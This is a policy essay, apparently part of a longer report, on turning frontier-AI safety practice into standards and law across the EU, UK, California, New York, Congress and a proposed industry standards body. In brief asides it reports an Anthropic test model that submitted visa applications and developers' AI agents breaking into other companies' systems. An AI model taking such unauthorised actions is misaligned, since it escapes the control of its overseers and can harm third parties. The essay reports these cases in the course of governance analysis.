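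The Frontier Model Forum (2025) agrees that outside assessments can confirm a developer's findings, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer. While assessments remain voluntary, a careful company that invites evaluators in may have its flaws published and look less safe than a careless company that refuses and keeps its flaws private.

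### Access that a company can withdraw

The UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it cannot compel a company to give it a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies and the American government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that after the White House asked in September for American agencies to test new models first, it took 17 days to restore the institute's access. In that time, a developer could release a model that the institute would otherwise have tested.

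Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. It could turn Inspect, its testing software, into an industry standard and help set requirements for private evaluators, who would be certified by the national accreditation service. This would give Britain more competent evaluators. But certification can't replace access, because a certified evaluator with no model to test would be in the same position as the institute was during those 17 days. Requiring access would take legislation, and a British law might still not help if a developer released its model only in the United States.

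Companies have recently promised more. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised independent evaluators access like an employee's, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They also want companies to give evaluators a reason for refusing any request for information, and to publish a plan for responding to their findings.

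Those terms would let outsiders check the promises fairly easily, since anyone could see that a quarterly report was missing. The evaluators' contracts should also require public notice if a company reduces or ends their access. Otherwise readers might not learn that the checking had stopped until something went wrong.

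## Turning good practice into standards and law

For now, each evaluator has to negotiate its own access to models and its own right to publish. A standards body or a legislature could make those terms general, but first it would have to turn advice into wording that an auditor can check or a court can enforce. There are four main ways to do this:

| Route | How long it takes | Who decides the content | How exact it is |
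|---|---|---|---|
| A law refers to "best practice" or the "state of the art" | No extra time once the law applies | Whoever writes the guidance that people accept | Vague, but keeps up with the science |
| A regulator backs a code of practice | About ten months for the EU's code | Appointed experts, after consultation | Fairly exact about procedure, less so about limits |
| A standards body adopts a standard | Usually about three years | National standards bodies and the experts they send | Often exact enough to check line by line |
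| A legislature writes the duty itself | Months to years | Elected politicians | Exact about deadlines and fines, usually general about methods |

The first route is already in use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art". California requires large developers to explain how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A regulator could cite the Network's July guidance as evidence of what those phrases mean. But a company could cite a different, less demanding document, and a court would have to choose between them.

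Legislation can also be quick. An expert group commissioned by California's governor published its final report in June 2025, and in September the governor signed a law that drew on it. But the law left testing methods to the companies, which is partly why it could pass so fast. Legislators can reasonably decide who must report an accident and how soon, but few could say how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task, and any number they chose might be out of date by the next session.

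### How standards bodies work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and a standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes a subject. The others vote on it, and several have to promise experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
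3. The committee comments on the draft and revises it until there is broad agreement.
4. The national bodies vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. The members hold a final vote if the text still needs technical changes, and ISO and IEC publish it.

ISO estimates that a standard takes about three years from proposal to publication. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow almost 150-fold in that time. Such trends seldom continue unchanged, but a test that a committee chose at the start would almost certainly be too easy by the end.

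The slow process has one advantage over everything governments and companies have signed since 2023. The United States and China are both full members of SC 42, and the American standards body runs its secretariat. Each country can vote against a text it dislikes, so a standard that passes with both their votes would show more agreement than a declaration that one of them did not sign.

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic and several other large developers are certified to it. An auditor checks that the company has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. Certification is good evidence that a company has a process for managing AI, but a company can pass without showing that any particular model is safe, because the standard contains no risk limit and no test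 for dangerous capabilities.

#### European standards

In Europe a standard can have legal force. When the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity": regulators must assume the company has met the matching legal duty unless they can show otherwise. A company can choose another method but must then prove that it is good enough.

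In 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce a set of AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed to exceptional measures, such as using small drafting groups and skipping the final vote where possible, hoping to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the delay had left companies without standards to follow.

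Those standards are for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and won't cover how to test whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon.

A third European body, ETSI, has worked faster. The UK government published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification within about three months and a full European standard within a year. The subject was narrow, a draft already existed and security engineers broadly agreed on what to do. Drafters who want a quick standard for frontier AI could look for the same conditions, perhaps by starting with how to record an evaluation's settings and leaving risk limits until later.

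People outside the industry have a harder time influencing these texts, partly because most charities, unlike large companies, can't pay someone to attend three years of meetings. ISO also sells its standards, so the public may have to pay to read them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that standards that give a presumption of conformity are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

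#### The British paper on development

On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its view of the emerging challenges facing frontier AI organisations. The institute hopes the paper will inform later standards. The paper's subject is wider than the Network's, since development includes what a company does with a model long before anyone evaluates the finished version. The institute has no vote at ISO, but Britain's national standards body does and could propose the paper's recommendations as new work.

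### The EU's code of practice

Frontier developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, before a European standard was ready, so the Act let them rely on a code of practice in the meantime. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from September 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

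The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that signs can use the Code to show that it obeys the law. Meta has the same legal duties but must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

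The chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most capable models. Besides the risk tiers, it commits them to:

- write a safety framework, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office
- evaluate each model for severe risks and continue to watch for them after release
- send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on the European market
- protect the model's weights against theft
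- have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable
- report serious incidents.

The duty to use outside evaluators is much firmer than most voluntary promises, which commit companies to outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, but it also makes a shortage of evaluators a legal excuse. The public may also learn little from the process, because companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

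The Code covers some companies that did not keep their Seoul commitments. Mistral, for example, never published a framework after Seoul, but it will have to write one and give it to a regulator if one of its models falls into the Act's top category.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

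### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, legislators rewrote much of it to resemble California's law, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

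| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory, by state-of-the-art methods | The company publishes its own method and must follow it | Much the same as California |
| Outside evaluation | Required under the Code, with exceptions | The company must disclose whether outsiders took part | Much the same as California |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
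| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines in the two states are small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. The laws probably work more by making broken promises public and giving employees somewhere to report them.

### One company under several laws

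Most of the differences between these laws are inconvenient, but a company can still comply with all of them. A company that must report to New York in 72 hours and to California in 15 days can send both reports within 72 hours. California's law also reduces duplication by letting state officials accept a federal incident report in place of a state report, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

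The rules also define reportable incidents differently. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. Under the EU's Code, the company has five days to make its first report. In California it has nothing to report, because the law there counts the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento would then have different incident counts for the same company, even though both records were accurate.

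The laws also reward different kinds of writing, because the EU's measurable risk tiers require precision while California's fines encourage vagueness. A developer can address this by writing two documents. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* distinguishes its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its approach to severe risks, from a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of that approach to specific regulatory duties. This is a sensible way to handle legal requirements, but an outsider has to read both documents to know what OpenAI has promised, and should check whether they ever conflict.

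European and American law could truly conflict over access to models. The Commission can require a developer to let Commission experts examine a model on the European market. If the US government banned exports of a model that Europeans were already using, as it did with Mythos over the summer, the developer might have to break European law to obey American law. Only an agreement between the two governments could prevent that, for example one that let each side's regulators keep their access during an export ban.

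### The White House task force

The US has no federal law of this kind, and the administration has relied on requests, voluntary agreements and its power over exports. An executive order in June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before a model's wide release. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) thought it could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

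In October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the first two appointments. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027.

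Stan (2026) describes the first weeks of the Super Intelligence (SI) Force in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". One of its leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around a model's safeguards. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. At a meeting, the Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but no new laws or rules were discussed.

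The SI Force also agreed the deadlines for the White House accord, including the one for hiring auditors by 31 December 2026. That deadline falls three months after the promise, far sooner than a standards body could manage, but the speed has made the accord less precise. The new internal controls have to monitor "critical areas", which nobody had fully defined, according to a Chinese report on 凤凰网 that drew on Semafor. Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times. That is a narrower question than whether the systems are dangerous, since a model could work as intended and still help someone attack a hospital.

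The companies' promises are voluntary, as Stan stresses, but they aren't entirely beyond the law. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that publicly announced an audit and never held one might face a similar claim. The FTC's chairman helps run the task force, so the agency could not easily claim to be unaware of the promise. However, nobody in the administration has suggested using the power this way.

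### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were more ambitious and were under consideration by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

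| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main form of control | Evaluations and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards | A licence before any release | Government safety standards and a power to block |
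| Internal models | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Tested before the company uses them itself |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the American testing centre limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or what companies put into developing them, and require set levels of human oversight. In effect, the centre could forbid a company from handing all its AI research over to AI. The Act would give legal force to the kind of limit OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating, but the centre would still have to decide what to measure and where to set the limit.

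The main practical difference between the bills is who does the testing. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for their fees and can handle classified information. But if each employee cost $300,000, the American centre's $10 million a year would pay for only 33 people, with nothing left for other expenses, and the SAFE AI Act would have them testing inside several companies at once. Private verifiers could expand faster, though someone would have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The Act would therefore be weaker in practice than its text suggests unless Congress also provided the money.

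The bill's other weakness is timing. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it would grow about 12-fold in that time. Regulators need some of the delay to hire staff and write standards, but duties to report incidents and admit evaluators could take effect earlier, as a first stage.

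#### Federal law and state law

Earlier proposals would have limited what the states could do. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first FRONTIER Act followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill required audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size, and that its sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones.

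None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had asked for this in September, in a letter to Senate leaders that Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others also signed. The letter called for a federal minimum that states could exceed, mandatory independent audits, and safety standards set by the government and "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026).

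Uniform rules are cheaper to follow, and a company can't build one model for New York and another for California. But state laws are the only laws in the US that now require frontier developers to report anything, and replacing them with a weak national law would leave less oversight than before. A federal minimum keeps that oversight while Congress finds out whether its own rules work. OpenAI has taken a similar position for now. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do and will support state legislation until Congress acts.

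The bills' prospects are uncertain. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

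### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that three of the largest developers were considering a self-regulatory body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the body's tentative name and expected tasks: setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said how the body would enforce any of this.

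Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. It is a private organisation funded by its members, and it can fine a firm or ban a person from the business. But much of its power comes from the government. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. In 2024 an American appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't lawfully hold that much power unsupervised.

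The Standards Authority would start with voluntary membership and no supervisor. If it told a member to delay a profitable model, the member could resign and release it anyway. The companies apparently knew this, because they first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

#### Self-interest and smaller rivals

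An obvious objection is that companies will choose standards they can already meet. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators shows why people worry. Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim favours strict regulation, and the bill was a discussion draft, not a final position. Still, if a developer with a reputation for caution proposes rules that suit its business, a committee of three developers may well do the same.

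Standards can also keep smaller companies out. If certified testing cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.025% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The authority could scale its requirements to a developer's size, as the first FRONTIER Act would have done, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. It would be better to tie the duties to capability and to subsidise testing for companies that can't afford it.

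Developers of open models face a different problem. A standard might require a company to monitor how customers use a model and cut off those who misuse it, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Google and OpenAI publish some open models, but all three founders earn most of their money from models they control, so they would lose little from such a rule. An open developer would reply that its models need other safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. That argument is fair only to the extent that those safeguards work, so a good standard would state the result every developer must achieve and let each choose the method. The authority's committees would also need to include open developers and people who don't work for any developer.

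#### Expertise, speed and the lack of an alternative

The companies' best reply is that they know the most about the subject. Their engineers have run more evaluations of frontier models than anyone else and have seen more of them fail. A body with technical staff could revise a test in weeks, whereas ISO needs years and Congress may never act. Federal oversight has stalled and no bill is close to passing, so in early 2027 the alternative to an industry standard may be no common American standard.

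American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff inspect and rate plants, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. Many people credit it with making plants safer. But the companies also had a government regulator that could shut a plant down, and each knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. Frontier developers don't yet have such a regulator, though they may have begun to worry about one another's accidents since their agents broke into other companies' systems.

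These arguments justify letting the companies draft standards, but they are a much weaker case for letting them judge their own compliance. Expertise helps companies write good tests, but it doesn't remove the temptation to pass a product that is about to make money. The Standards Authority could deal with much of the suspicion by publishing its drafts for comment, giving outsiders a majority on its board, and announcing every refusal to follow its rules and every resignation. A legislature could then adopt the standards that proved useful and leave the rest. Antitrust is also a risk, and a greater one for three competitors acting alone than for a body that Congress has authorised.

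### Standards led by the United States

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called on the US to lead an international coalition that would coordinate global AI standards, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). The next day, 21 countries published their own appeal to the United Nations. Stan adds that OpenAI's proposal covers AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI also supports the Appia Foundation, and describes the foundation's next task as making safety practices work across organisations, jurisdictions and supply chains.

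OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that the US must set its own rules at home before it can lead other countries. The argument has some merit. American officials would find it awkward to urge mandatory testing on Japan or Canada while it remained voluntary in the US, and Europe already has a law and a code that other countries can copy. The longer the US goes without a law, the more likely those countries are to start from the European text.

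A coalition of governments that largely agree could move faster than ISO, and it would cover most of the companies at the frontier. But China would be outside it, and countries that don't want the leading AI companies' home government to write everyone else's rules might be too. An American-led coalition might also leave out measures the American government dislikes, such as a body with the power to verify compliance.

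The two approaches can be combined. ISO and IEC let a recognised organisation submit an existing specification, which then goes almost directly to a vote by the national bodies. A coalition, or the companies' Standards Authority, could write a test method, use it for a year, correct it and then submit it. China and every other member could then vote on it, and if it failed, its sponsors would learn which countries objected and to what.
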